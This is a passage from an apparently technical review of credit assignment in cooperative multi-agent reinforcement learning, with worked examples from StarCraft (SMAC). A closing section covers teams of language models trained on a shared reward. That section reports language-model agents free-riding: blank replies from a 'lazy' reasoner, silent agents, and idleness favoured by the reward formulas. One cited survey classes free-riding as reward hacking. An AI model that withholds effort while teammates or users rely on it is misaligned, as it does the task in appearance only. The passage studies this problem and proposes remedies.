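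The subtraction leaves the average update unchanged, so COMA shares the limits of the difference reward. It also works badly once the Marine nearly always hides. If the Marine attacks only once in 1,000 decisions, hiding has an advantage of −0.02, and almost all of the update towards attacking comes from that one attack. The critic has seen few attacks by then, so its estimate of 50 may also be wrong.

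On SMAC, COMA did worse overall than QMIX in Samvelyan and colleagues' 2019 comparison.

### Credit from the team's total

VDN and QMIX never calculate a counterfactual. They learn individual values by fitting the team's total, which VDN treats as a simple sum.

Suppose a battle is worth 60 to a team of two if both Marines attack, 30 if only one does and 0 if neither does. If hiding counts as 0, VDN can fit all these totals only by valuing each Marine's attack at 30. It therefore finds each agent's contribution without seeing individual rewards, but it needs varied experience to do so. If one Marine always hides, the data contain no evidence of what its attack would add.

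Both methods also guarantee that when each agent chooses its own highest-valued action, the combination has the highest value the team has learned. The drawback of this guarantee is that neither method can represent the hunt properly.

LIIR (learning individual intrinsic reward), a 2019 method, gives each agent a private bonus on top of the team reward. The agents train on the combined reward, and the algorithm then adjusts the bonuses to make the updated agents earn more team reward. If a bonus encourages a Marine to hide while its team loses points, the algorithm should shrink that bonus.

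In principle, LIIR could reward agents for attacking before attacking has proved worthwhile. But it adjusts these bonuses in small steps, guided by the same team reward. In the hunt with r = 1 and p = 2, the team's expected reward in one step is 5π² − 4π if both agents try with probability π. This falls as π rises to 0.4. If the agents start at π = 1/3, trying slightly more often therefore lowers the team's expected reward, so LIIR would learn to discourage it.

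### How local rewards bring selfish caution back

Credit assignment would be unnecessary if every agent had its own reward from the start. In SMAC, for example, each Marine could earn points for the damage it deals and incur the ally-loss penalty only for its own losses.

Suppose two Marines attack together at p = 0.5. The one in front deals 20 points of damage and dies, for a penalty of 27.5 points. It shields the Marine behind it, which deals 60 points of damage and takes none. If the front Marine stays back, neither attacks and both earn 0.

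| Reward for the front Marine | Attack | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Shared team reward | 52.5 | 0 |
| Its own reward | −7.5 | 0 |

The front Marine should attack if it is trained on the team reward, but if it is trained on its own reward, it should stay behind, even though this hurts the team. Removing the penalty would make its attack worth 20, but it would still stay behind if it could deal 30 points of damage from there, however much its teammate needed the cover.

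A compromise is to start with local rewards and gradually move to the team's. OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, trained with such a schedule. Its designers called the weight on the team reward "team spirit", written τ here:

reward for agent i = (1 − τ) × its own reward + τ × the average reward of the team

Early in training, a low τ lets agents learn basic skills from a clear signal. As τ rises, they gain more from helping each other. In the example, the team average is 26.25 points, so the front Marine gains from attacking once τ exceeds 22%. If a decoy dies without dealing damage, its own reward is −27.5 and the team average is 16.25, so it gains from the sacrifice only when τ exceeds 63%.

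Until then, the schedule trains the decoy to protect itself. The decoy has to unlearn this later, when most training schedules allow less exploration. OpenAI Five's success shows that agents can adapt to such a change, but the system had so many other parts that it is hard to tell how much the mixing helped.

### Counting a teammate's reward only when it is relevant

Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, mix rewards according to who can affect whom. Their method always counts an agent's own rewards. It counts a teammate's rewards only from the first moment when the agent's action could have influenced that teammate:

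credit for agent j = Σᵢ Σ γᵏ × (agent i's reward k steps later), for k ≥ Tⱼᵢ

Tⱼᵢ is the number of steps agent j's influence takes to reach agent i, directly or through other agents. If two Marines fight at opposite ends of the map and can't affect each other for 50 steps, neither learns from the rewards the other earns in that time. The method amounts to using local rewards if agents never affect each other, and to ordinary learning from the team reward if they all affect each other immediately.

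When it is known which agents affect each other, leaving out irrelevant rewards removes noise without changing the average update. Le and Ta prove that if the agents don't affect each other, the number of samples sufficient for their simplest version grows with the square of the team size, compared with the cube for standard learning. This advantage disappears when every agent affects every other.

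In most tasks nobody knows the links between agents, so the method has to learn them. One network predicts an agent's action from that agent's situation. A second network also uses a teammate's situation before and after the action. If this extra information reduces uncertainty about the action by more than about 10%, the action has probably affected the teammate, and the algorithm links the two agents.

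Le and Ta tested learned links on six versions of Level-Based Foraging, a grid game in which agents collect food and must work together to collect some items. They added the links to MAPPO and to independent PPO (IPPO), in which each agent learns from its own observations. The scores are averages over the middle half of the results.

| Learner | Local rewards | Team reward | Learned links |
|---|---|---|---|
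| IPPO | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| MAPPO | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

These are large gains, and with MAPPO the learned links did almost as well as links drawn by hand. But the learned links brought no improvement on SMAClite, the most relevant benchmark here. Le and Ta acknowledge that their procedure may fail when what happens next depends more on the agents' situations than on their actions. This is often the case in battles, where a Marine can draw fire just by being present.

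A missing link would be especially harmful for a decoy. A decoy helps its teammates indirectly, by leading enemies away, so a network that compares pairs of teammates could easily fail to detect its effect on them. The decoy would then receive the full penalty for its own death but no credit for the victory, and would learn the same selfish caution as under local rewards.

### The success of independent PPO

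All these methods may be unnecessary. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020), de Witt, Gupta and colleagues trained agents with IPPO on the team reward alone. Each agent treated its teammates as part of the environment, with no central critic and no division of the team's value. IPPO matched or beat the leading joint methods on SMAC with little tuning. They suggest that IPPO copes well with teammates' changing behaviour, which is plausible because PPO limits how much a policy can change in each update.

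This is strong evidence that good play on SMAC doesn't require explicit credit assignment, but much weaker evidence about teams that abandon the fight, because SMAC's default reward gives points even for a lone, hopeless attack. An agent can therefore learn that attacking is worthwhile without help from its teammates.

Results from two tasks that aren't battles suggest that the success of independent learning depends on the reward and the size of the team. Like IPPO, PPO-MA is a PPO method without value decomposition, and in Fu and colleagues' bridge task it failed at much smaller team sizes than tuned QMIX did. In the foraging tests, IPPO improved from 0.68 to 0.89 when the learned links limited whose rewards counted. A direct test would train IPPO on SMAC with p = 1, where VDN and QMIX failed on many maps.

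### Forgiving teammates for their mistakes

If agents hold back because bad teammates make good actions look bad, they could simply give bad outcomes less weight. Hysteretic learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, does this with two learning rates. When an outcome is better than expected, the agent raises its estimate at the normal rate. When it is worse, the agent lowers the estimate more slowly:

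new estimate = old estimate + α × error, if the error is positive

new estimate = old estimate + b × α × error, if the error is negative

where b is between 0 and 1. In the hunt with r = 1 and p = 2, suppose the teammate tries a third of the time. An ordinary learner values trying at −1 and moving at −2/3 (moving isn't worth 0, because the teammate sometimes makes a lone attempt). With b = 0.1, the estimates settle at +0.5 for trying and about −0.1 for moving, so the agent tries to catch the prey.

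In general, for this hunt, a hysteretic learner prefers trying as long as

p < r(2 + b)/(3b)

| Weight on bad outcomes (b) | Largest penalty the learner tolerates |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary learning) | 1.00 × r |
| 0.9 | 1.07 × r |
| 0.5 | 1.67 × r |
| 0.1 | 7.00 × r |

Forgiveness can therefore overcome a severe penalty if there is a lot of it, but a little has almost no effect. Once both hunters prefer to try, they nearly always succeed, so the optimistic estimate is about right.

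The optimism is a mistake if the prey itself is dangerous. Suppose that, whatever the teammate does, an attempt earns 1 a third of the time and loses 2 otherwise, while moving is worth 0. The true value of trying is −1, but with b = 0.1 the agent again settles on an estimate of +0.5. It sees the same outcomes as before, so it can't tell a careless partner from a dangerous prey. Practice can't make the attempt safer in this case, and the agent keeps attacking at a loss.

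Lenient learning, an idea from Panait and colleagues in 2006, reduces this danger by making forgiveness temporary. At first, the agent ignores most bad outcomes of an action, but it ignores fewer each time it tries the action, until it counts them all. This gives careless teammates time to improve, and if the prey itself is dangerous, the estimate still eventually falls to −1 and the agent gives up. But if the agent stops forgiving before its teammates have learned to join in, it goes back to holding off.

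### Weighted QMIX

Weighted QMIX applies a similar idea to the team's value instead of each agent's. It trains two estimates of that value: one that can represent any pattern of values over joint actions, and one with QMIX's restricted form, which lets agents act alone. Because the restricted estimate can't fit everything, the algorithm gives some of its errors more weight than others. In the version that *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses for comparison, an error has full weight if the restricted estimate is too low and a smaller weight, w, if it is too high. Joint actions that do better than expected therefore affect the restricted estimate more than those that do worse.

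As the eight-agent hunt showed, this doesn't help until the team has tried a good joint action. The value of w also matters. When Weighted QMIX, a related method, was tested on 6h_vs_8z, a weight of 0.9 worked best and 0.75 was close, but 0.5 and 0.25 did clearly worse because the algorithm learned too little from its overestimates. A weight of 0.9 would raise the tolerable penalty in the hunt by only 7%. A severe penalty calls for much lower weights, and although Weighted QMIX doesn't follow the hysteretic formula exactly, its results suggest that such weights damage learning elsewhere.

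Weighted QMIX can also get stuck when the best action changes. In a small game from the same paper, two agents each choose A, B or C. They earn 8 if both choose A, 7 if both choose B and 6 if both choose C. After training, the researchers swapped the rewards for A and C. QMIX couldn't find the best pair before or after the swap, and Weighted QMIX failed to switch to C.

### Keeping the attack as a second choice

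The best action also changes during real training. An unskilled team may be right to avoid a fight that it would win with more skill. By the time it has improved, it may attack too rarely to learn that attacking is now the better choice.

*Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* keeps such alternatives alive. Its method, S2Q, learns several versions of the team's value:

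1. The first version finds the joint action that looks best.
2. The second learns from the same experience but subtracts a large amount from the value of that joint action, so the next-best one comes out on top.
3. The third subtracts from both and finds another alternative.

During training, the team is more likely to choose candidates with higher estimated values. The odds depend on the gap in value divided by a temperature, which the researchers set to 0.1. With two candidates, a team that values attacking 0.1 below moving attacks 27% of the time, but only 0.7% of the time if the gap is 0.5. In half of the training episodes, the team follows its best candidate throughout, apart from occasional random actions.

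All agents have to choose the same candidate, so they communicate during training. If six Hydralisks each independently chose to attack 27% of the time, all six would attack together about once in 2,600 steps. When they share one choice, they all attack in 27% of steps. After training, the agents use only the first version and no longer need to communicate.

The researchers compared S2Q with altered versions on six of the harder SMAC maps, with five training runs for each.

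| Method | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| S2Q | 73.4% |
| S2Q without the extra weight on underestimates | 70.6% |
| S2Q that learns the alternatives but never deliberately tries them | 55.2% |
| S2Q that chooses among candidates at random | 48.1% |
| S2Q in which each agent chooses separately | 46.2% |
| QMIX | 43.9% |

Most of the gain disappears if the agents don't coordinate their choice, which fits the idea behind *UNeVEn* and Policy Resonance that teammates need to explore together. The weighting borrowed from Weighted QMIX contributes little. S2Q also helped other methods, especially on 6h_vs_8z, where it raised VDN's win rate from 9% to 48% and QPLEX's from 3% to 41%, but VDN improved by only 2 percentage points on 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

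The team's behaviour on 6h_vs_8z is the closest this research comes to showing agents learning to stop avoiding a fight. Early in training, the Hydralisks mostly moved and rarely attacked, which the researchers interpret as putting survival first. By 5 million steps, they preferred to attack, and the win rate had risen with the share of attacks. The reward didn't penalise losses, so the early caution probably came from poor learning. But Hydralisks also have to move to kite, so a low attack rate doesn't prove that they were avoiding the fight. The paper doesn't show whether the QMIX team went through the same stage and failed to get past it.

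Trying alternatives with S2Q doesn't always lead to more fighting. On the map 5z_vs_1ul, five Zealots face a single Ultralisk that is much stronger than any one of them. The team first favoured attacking, but later learned to move to join a distant ally before the fight, and it survived longer and won more often. On a version of 5m_vs_6m with varied opponents, the preference also shifted from attacking to moving. S2Q has an advantage over simply rewarding agents for attacking because it helps them find whichever behaviour earns more reward.

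None of these tests included a penalty for losing allies. A high penalty could make attacking look so much worse than moving that the team would almost never attack, or that the three candidates it kept would all be ways of moving.

### Agents that fear the worst outcomes

The methods so far judge an action by its average return. Risk-sensitive methods learn the whole range of possible returns and can give more weight to the bad or good ones. One common measure, conditional value at risk, averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 20%. *RiskQ* (Shen, Ma and colleagues, 2023) by default uses the Wang measure, which counts every outcome but gives bad ones extra weight.

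Suppose a fight earns 200 points if the team wins and loses 50 if it doesn't, while hiding earns 0. An agent's attitude to risk determines how likely a win must be before it fights. The figures below use the standard formula for the Wang measure.

| Attitude | Fighting looks better if the chance of winning exceeds |
|---|---|
| Risk-seeking (Wang, −0.75) | 6% |
| Neutral (the average) | 20% |
| Cautious (Wang, 0.75, the RiskQ default) | 46% |
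| Very cautious (average of the worst 20%) | 84% |

A cautious team would refuse many fights that are worth taking on average. A team whose members have different attitudes to risk would do even worse. For example, if the chance of winning together is 30%, a risk-neutral Marine attacks and a cautious one hides, so the risk-neutral Marine fights alone.

RiskQ is designed to prevent this mismatch. It models each quantile of the team's return, from the worst to the best, as a weighted sum of the same quantiles of the agents' own returns. This guarantees that when every agent picks its best action under a given risk measure, the team's joint action is also the best under that measure. To illustrate what happens without this guarantee, Shen and colleagues draw an agent that doubts its teammates and runs away from the enemy.

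Shen and colleagues tested this by giving about half of the agents a different risk measure from the rest. The teams did much worse on most maps, whether that half was more cautious, neutral or risk-seeking. It made little difference on the easy map 2s_vs_1sc, which has only two agents. These results support giving agents consistent attitudes to risk, but the researchers report only win rates and returns. They didn't count how often agents ran away, so the drawing remains an illustration.

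More surprisingly, RiskQ with its cautious default was among the best methods on several SMAC maps and beat a version of itself that used the average. Shen and colleagues suggest that caution keeps units alive longer, which helps them kill every enemy.

The default reward is another reason caution did no harm. Under that reward, even the worst result of attacking is usually better than hiding, so a cautious agent has no reason to avoid the fight, though it may fight more safely. An ally-loss penalty can give it a reason to stay away, because the worst result of attacking may then be worse than hiding.

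Shen and colleagues tested RiskQ in a setting they call dilemmatic, where agents explored more during training and lost reward when their own side took damage. RiskQ had the best win rates on 3s_vs_5z and MMM2 over at least five training runs, though the paper shows these as curves without exact figures. So moderate caution doesn't inevitably make a penalised team hide. However, 3s_vs_5z particularly suits cautious agents because its Stalkers have to kite. A map like 8m, where the team has to accept losses to win, would be a harder test.

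RiskQ also did best in a game where two agents cross a grid beside a cliff. They lose 1 point per step and 100 if either falls, and score highest by arriving together. Most of the danger comes from the cliff, and caution about it is sensible.

### Bold with teammates, careful with the enemy

The hunt and the dangerous prey call for opposite attitudes to risk, so an agent needs to know where the risk comes from. *Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes agent-wise risk, which comes from other agents' unpredictable actions, from environment-wise risk, which comes from chance in the environment.

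*Disentangling Sources of Risk for Distributional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduces DRIMA, a method with separate risk settings for teammates and the environment. Agents can be optimistic about their teammates, who may learn to cooperate, and neutral about the environment, which won't. Ideally, such an agent would try to catch the prey in the original hunt, because a partner could learn to join in, but would leave the dangerous prey alone.

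Son and colleagues report that DRIMA clearly beat earlier methods in various SMAC scenarios. It also did well in some scenarios where the other methods learned only very poor policies, including those with changed rewards, different exploration schedules or unreliable agents. According to the review *Risk Sensitivity in Markov Games and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the combination that worked was optimism about teammates and neutrality about the environment. One would expect this if relative overgeneralisation was holding the other methods back.

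Optimism about teammates is less useful if they can't improve. In one RiskQ experiment, one Stalker on 3s_vs_5z acted at random half the time during testing, and RiskQ did better than DRIMA. The two algorithms differ in too many ways for this result to prove that optimism made the difference, but it is better to treat a broken or permanently random teammate as part of the environment.

The environment can also be more dangerous in use than it was in training. In *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026) train VDN, QMIX and QTRAN on pessimistic estimates that allow for such differences. Their teams performed better under unfamiliar conditions in simulations of energy and sustainability problems and in a StarCraft game. With an ally-loss penalty, though, pessimism about the enemy lowers the estimated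 value of attacking, while hiding safely is still worth 0, so a team trained this way could learn to avoid fights it would usually win.

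## Do teams of language models trained on a shared reward also stop contributing?

Researchers also use shared rewards to train teams of language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The agents in a team are often copies of one model with different instructions or information. They exchange messages while they work on a problem, and the team receives a reward for the result, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

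A common training method has the team attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the average. When an attempt scores above average, training makes every token that any agent wrote in it more likely. If one agent wrote one useless line while its teammate solved the problem, training therefore reinforces that line as strongly as the teammate's solution.

Such an agent can hold back by saying little, deferring to a teammate's answer, or stopping before the problem is solved. Unlike a hidden Marine, it has no ally-loss penalty to avoid, because no agent dies in these tasks. Silence can also be the best choice for an agent with nothing useful to add, since generating no tokens saves computing time.

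The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free-riding under a shared reward as one of five recurring forms of reward hacking in these teams. Free-riding is reward hacking under the definition applied to SMAC only if the team earns more reward while solving fewer problems. A team that solves fewer problems because one member is idle usually earns less reward, so the idleness is more likely caused by poor learning.

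### A partner that replies with nothing

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence of laziness. It studies ReMA, a system in which two agents take turns on mathematics problems. A planner decides what to do next, and a reasoner is supposed to do the calculations. Both use the same model weights and learn from whether the final answer is correct.

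In one example, the team had to count the possible arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planner noticed that L appears twice but missed the second E, and calculated 2,520. The reasoner's reply was blank. The planner then declared the work finished, and the reasoner submitted 2,520. The correct answer is 1,260, and a partner that checked the letters could have caught the error.

To measure laziness, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's access to one turn of the conversation and recorded how much its predictions for the next turn changed. A small change meant that the blocked turn had little influence. Both agents had substantial influence before training. During training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew.

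The effect on accuracy was less clear. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the team scored 75.0% before training and 74.4% afterwards, a difference of three problems. Instructing the planner to leave the calculation to its partner, and the reasoner never to send an empty reply, raised the score to 75.6%, but the reasoner still had less influence than before training.

### Does the training formula favour short conversations?

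Zhang and colleagues blame the way the training algorithm divides each turn's contribution to the update by the number of turns in the attempt. If two attempts are equally successful but one takes two turns and the other six, each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the short attempt and 1/6 in the long one. Other things being equal, the model therefore learns three times as strongly from a turn in the short attempt. Attempts with blank or copied replies did have fewer turns during the first 20 training steps.

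This explanation is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues also claim that the formula penalises short failures less than long ones, but their theorem implies the opposite, since the weight of 1/2 applies to failures too. The rewards and penalties within a group also cancel out on average, so if lazy attempts succeed as often as the others at the same problem, the stronger encouragement for short successes should roughly balance the stronger discouragement for short failures. The division can speed up a drift towards laziness, but something else must first make lazy attempts more successful.

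That could be the lazy-agent problem that Sunehag and colleagues described. Once the planner can solve most problems itself, a reasoner that is still learning may add more errors than it corrects. Zhang and colleagues don't test this explanation separately.

### Rewarding influence

Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, changes the training in three ways:

- It no longer divides by the number of turns.
- It adds a bonus for turns that influence the next one. The algorithm removes a turn, checks how the probability of the next turn changes, and averages the result over similar turns from other attempts.
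- It lets the reasoner discard its earlier replies and start again. A restart earns a reward if ignoring those replies makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

The influence and restart signals each have a weight of 0.1, compared with 1 for the team's result. The printed formula for influence subtracts in the wrong order, so it would penalise influential turns. The order is probably a misprint, since the reasoner's influence rose steadily in the experiments.

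The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

| Model size | Two agents, untrained | Two agents, ReMA training | Two agents, Dr. MAMR | One agent, trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 30.6% | 42.6% | 48.1% | 45.7% |
| 7 billion | 50.2% | 52.0% | 58.4% | 55.1% |
| 14 billion | 55.4% | 57.2% | 62.5% | 58.1% |

ReMA training improved the team's average scores despite the laziness, but the team still did worse than a single trained agent. With Dr. MAMR, the team did better than the single agent. But some of the benchmarks are small. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the 7-billion-parameter team's improvement from 13.3% to 20% amounts to two more correct answers. Zhang and colleagues also used examples prepared by GPT-4o to teach the model to restart, and the team trained with ReMA apparently didn't receive them.

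Removing any part of the remedy lowered accuracy. On OlympiadBench, the full method scored 52.3%, compared with 47.9% when the algorithm still divided by the number of turns, 45.3% without the influence bonus and 50.6% without restarts. These scores don't show how much each part reduced laziness. Having a separate model score every turn failed to fix ReMA, because training collapsed after about 30 steps.

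An influence bonus can reward a confident mistake as much as a good idea, because the mistake can influence a teammate just as much. The reward for the final answer has to correct for this.

### A team reward that doesn't pay for quitting

In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained groups of four identical agents with no assigned roles. Each agent works on its own copy of the task and decides when to send or read messages. An agent that stops without calling a tool becomes idle and uses no resources until a message wakes it.

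The team reward is

R = S × (1 − λ × share of the token allowance used)

where S is 1 if at least one agent finds the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The share covers the whole team, and λ = 0.25. A team that succeeds with half of its allowance earns 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. A team that fails earns 0, however much it spent.

Jha and colleagues charge for tokens only after a success because charging for failures would reward a failing team for giving up early. The alternative would be R = S − λ × share used:

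| Result | Allowance used | Actual reward | Reward if failures paid too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 50% | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Success | 100% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Failure | 100% | 0 | −0.25 |
| Failure | 50% | 0 | −0.125 |
| Failure, quitting at once | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Under the alternative reward, a team that would use its whole allowance should try only if its chance of success exceeds 25%. Under the actual reward, trying is worthwhile whenever success is possible. The last Marine faces the same kind of choice, but with a penalty for losing allies instead of a penalty for using tokens.

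Teams early in training would be especially likely to quit if failed attempts were penalized for the allowance they used. In one task, each agent knows a private number and the team must list all the numbers in order. During the first 20 training updates, teams succeeded in about 3% of attempts, and the published figures imply that they used about a third of their allowance. With the penalty, their average reward would be 0.03 − 0.25 × 0.33 = −0.05, so quitting at once would be better. A trained team that succeeds 93% of the time would not have this reason to quit, but a team early in training might never reach that level.

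The training method would make this problem worse. It compares eight attempts at each problem and divides each reward's difference from the average by the standard deviation. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, all eight fail on about 78% of problems. Under the actual reward, all eight then get 0 and the team learns nothing. But if failed attempts were penalized for the allowance they used, and four used 100% of it while four used 20%, their rewards would be −0.25 and −0.05, which become −1 and +1 after the division. The team would then learn to stop early as strongly as it learns to solve a problem when half of its attempts succeed. This is a prediction from the formula, since none of Jha and colleagues' experiments penalizes failures.

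The actual reward can still favour idleness in a team that succeeds. Suppose three agents in a team of four use their full allowances, the fourth stays idle, and the team finds the answer 80% of the time. The team has used 0.75 of its total allowance, so it earns 0.8 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.75) = 0.65. If the fourth agent also uses its full allowance, the team has to succeed more than 86.7% of the time to earn more, so the fourth agent should stay idle if it would raise the success rate by less than 6.7 percentage points.

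### When a shared reward makes agents speak

Early in training on the number task, about half of the teams had an agent that never sent its number. By the end, about 80% of teams had settled on one broadcast per agent. The success rate on new problems rose from 1.6% to 93.2%, and the trained teams used about 3% of their allowance during training. Sending few messages was efficient here, as long as each agent sent its one essential message.

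Agents rewarded only for their own correct answers instead learned to wait for their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and many never sent them. These teams succeeded only 12.5% of the time. Sharing a number helps only the agent's teammates, so an agent with individual rewards has no direct reason to do it. The front Marine stays back for a similar reason when it earns only its own reward.

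Individual rewards did not hurt performance in a second task, where agents searched a maze for an exit, because an agent could benefit from its teammates' reports and still find the exit itself. Teams found the exit in 90.6% of attempts with individual rewards and 89.6% with the shared reward. Teams that couldn't send messages found it in 70.3%.

The number task is unusually favourable to a shared reward. If one agent stays silent, the team can succeed only by guessing that agent's number, so silence does large and obvious harm. Jha and colleagues also note that each agent's training signal gets noisier as the team grows. They trained only teams of four, used small models and ran each training condition once.

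*Stronger-MAS* (2025) adds a weighted team reward to a reward for each agent's own role. For example, when one agent writes code and another writes tests for it, the team reward depends on whether the program passes a trusted set of tests. A role reward can keep an agent active, but it can also reward work that doesn't help the team, as can the early stage of OpenAI Five's "team spirit" schedule.

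### Larger teams without individual credit

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, with 120 billion parameters, to act as an organisation. One agent, the CEO, can hire up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model. Every token they write receives the same collective training signal, with no estimate of who contributed what. The results suggest that a team can learn useful cooperation without explicit credit assignment, as does the success of independent PPO on SMAC.

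The training includes some protection against inactivity. The team loses reward if the CEO hires fewer specialists than its budget allows. In several tasks where rewards can be negative, the algorithm also ignores attempts that earned nothing. Suppose that in three attempts at a trading task, one loses 20, one loses 10 and one does nothing. The inactive attempt has the best result, so ordinary training would encourage it. Ignoring it removes that encouragement, although doing nothing would still earn more than a losing trade.

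Agents became more involved in each other's work during training. The share of attempts in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to almost 60%, and the share with at least one peer review rose from 40% to 67%. In software projects, lead roles grew from about 1% to 11% of hires. These leads did much of the building and took twice as many production actions as other specialists. More of the other specialists tested and reviewed the work.

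This unequal division of labour isn't necessarily laziness, since a reviewer that writes little code can still find an important error. But an agent's job title and offers of help don't prove that it contributed, and Zarov and colleagues don't measure how the team performs without each specialist.

The number of lines of code grew as the number of specialists to the power 0.41, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as one. Coordination took 12% of their time with one specialist and 30% with eight. Many tasks also had a fixed specification, which limits how much code is useful. In open-ended tasks the exponent was 0.66, so eight specialists wrote about 3.9 times as much as one. Free-riding could explain part of the shortfall, but so could coordination and fixed specifications.

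The trained model scored an average of 3.6 percentage points higher across 16 benchmarks with a team of eight specialists than as a single agent. On the benchmarks where the team did better, a single agent that generated as many tokens as the team recovered about four fifths of the gain. The team's main advantage was speed, since it reached similar scores in about a third of the estimated time. Zarov and colleagues didn't train a single-agent model with the same computing budget, so the benefit of team training itself remains uncertain.

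Cooperation became less reliable in some games that weren't part of the training. In a stag hunt, eight agents each chose between a guaranteed reward and a joint hunt that needed at least six of them. The share that joined the hunt fell from 98% to 56% over training. The agents increasingly mentioned the safety of the guaranteed reward, but openly selfish reasoning didn't increase. This resembles relative overgeneralisation, except that these agents were reasoning about unreliable partners during the game, whereas SMAC agents learn from averages over many battles. There was no comparison model trained on individual rewards, so it's unclear whether the collective reward caused the decline.

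### How far the StarCraft findings carry over

The reward calculations carry over best to language-model teams because they don't depend on what kind of agent is learning. If trying usually earns less than doing nothing, training can favour inactivity, whether the task is a battle, trading or a mathematics problem. The problem of noise in large teams should carry over too, although nobody has measured it in language-model teams as carefully as in Fu and colleagues' bridge task.

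Relative overgeneralisation may be weaker at the start of training for language models than for untrained SMAC agents, because language models can already follow instructions and often solve part of the task. A very small model can still be an unreliable teammate, as the initial success rate of 1.6% on the number task suggests. The specific failures of VDN and QMIX don't apply directly, because these language-model methods compare whole attempts and don't learn a separate value for each agent's actions.

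The findings about death and wasted time steps are less relevant to language models. An idle language model doesn't have to keep acting until a time limit, so shortening its episodes would save little. Training instead wastes computing time when every attempt at a problem fails, because the algorithm then has no difference in reward to learn from.

None of these studies tests whether language-model agents give up after a setback, as SMAC survivors may do after losing their teammates. Zhang and colleagues' reasoner left its reply blank while the problem was still easy to solve, and the silent agents in the number task appeared mostly at the start of training. Both cases resemble Sunehag and colleagues' lazy agent more than the lone Hydralisk.
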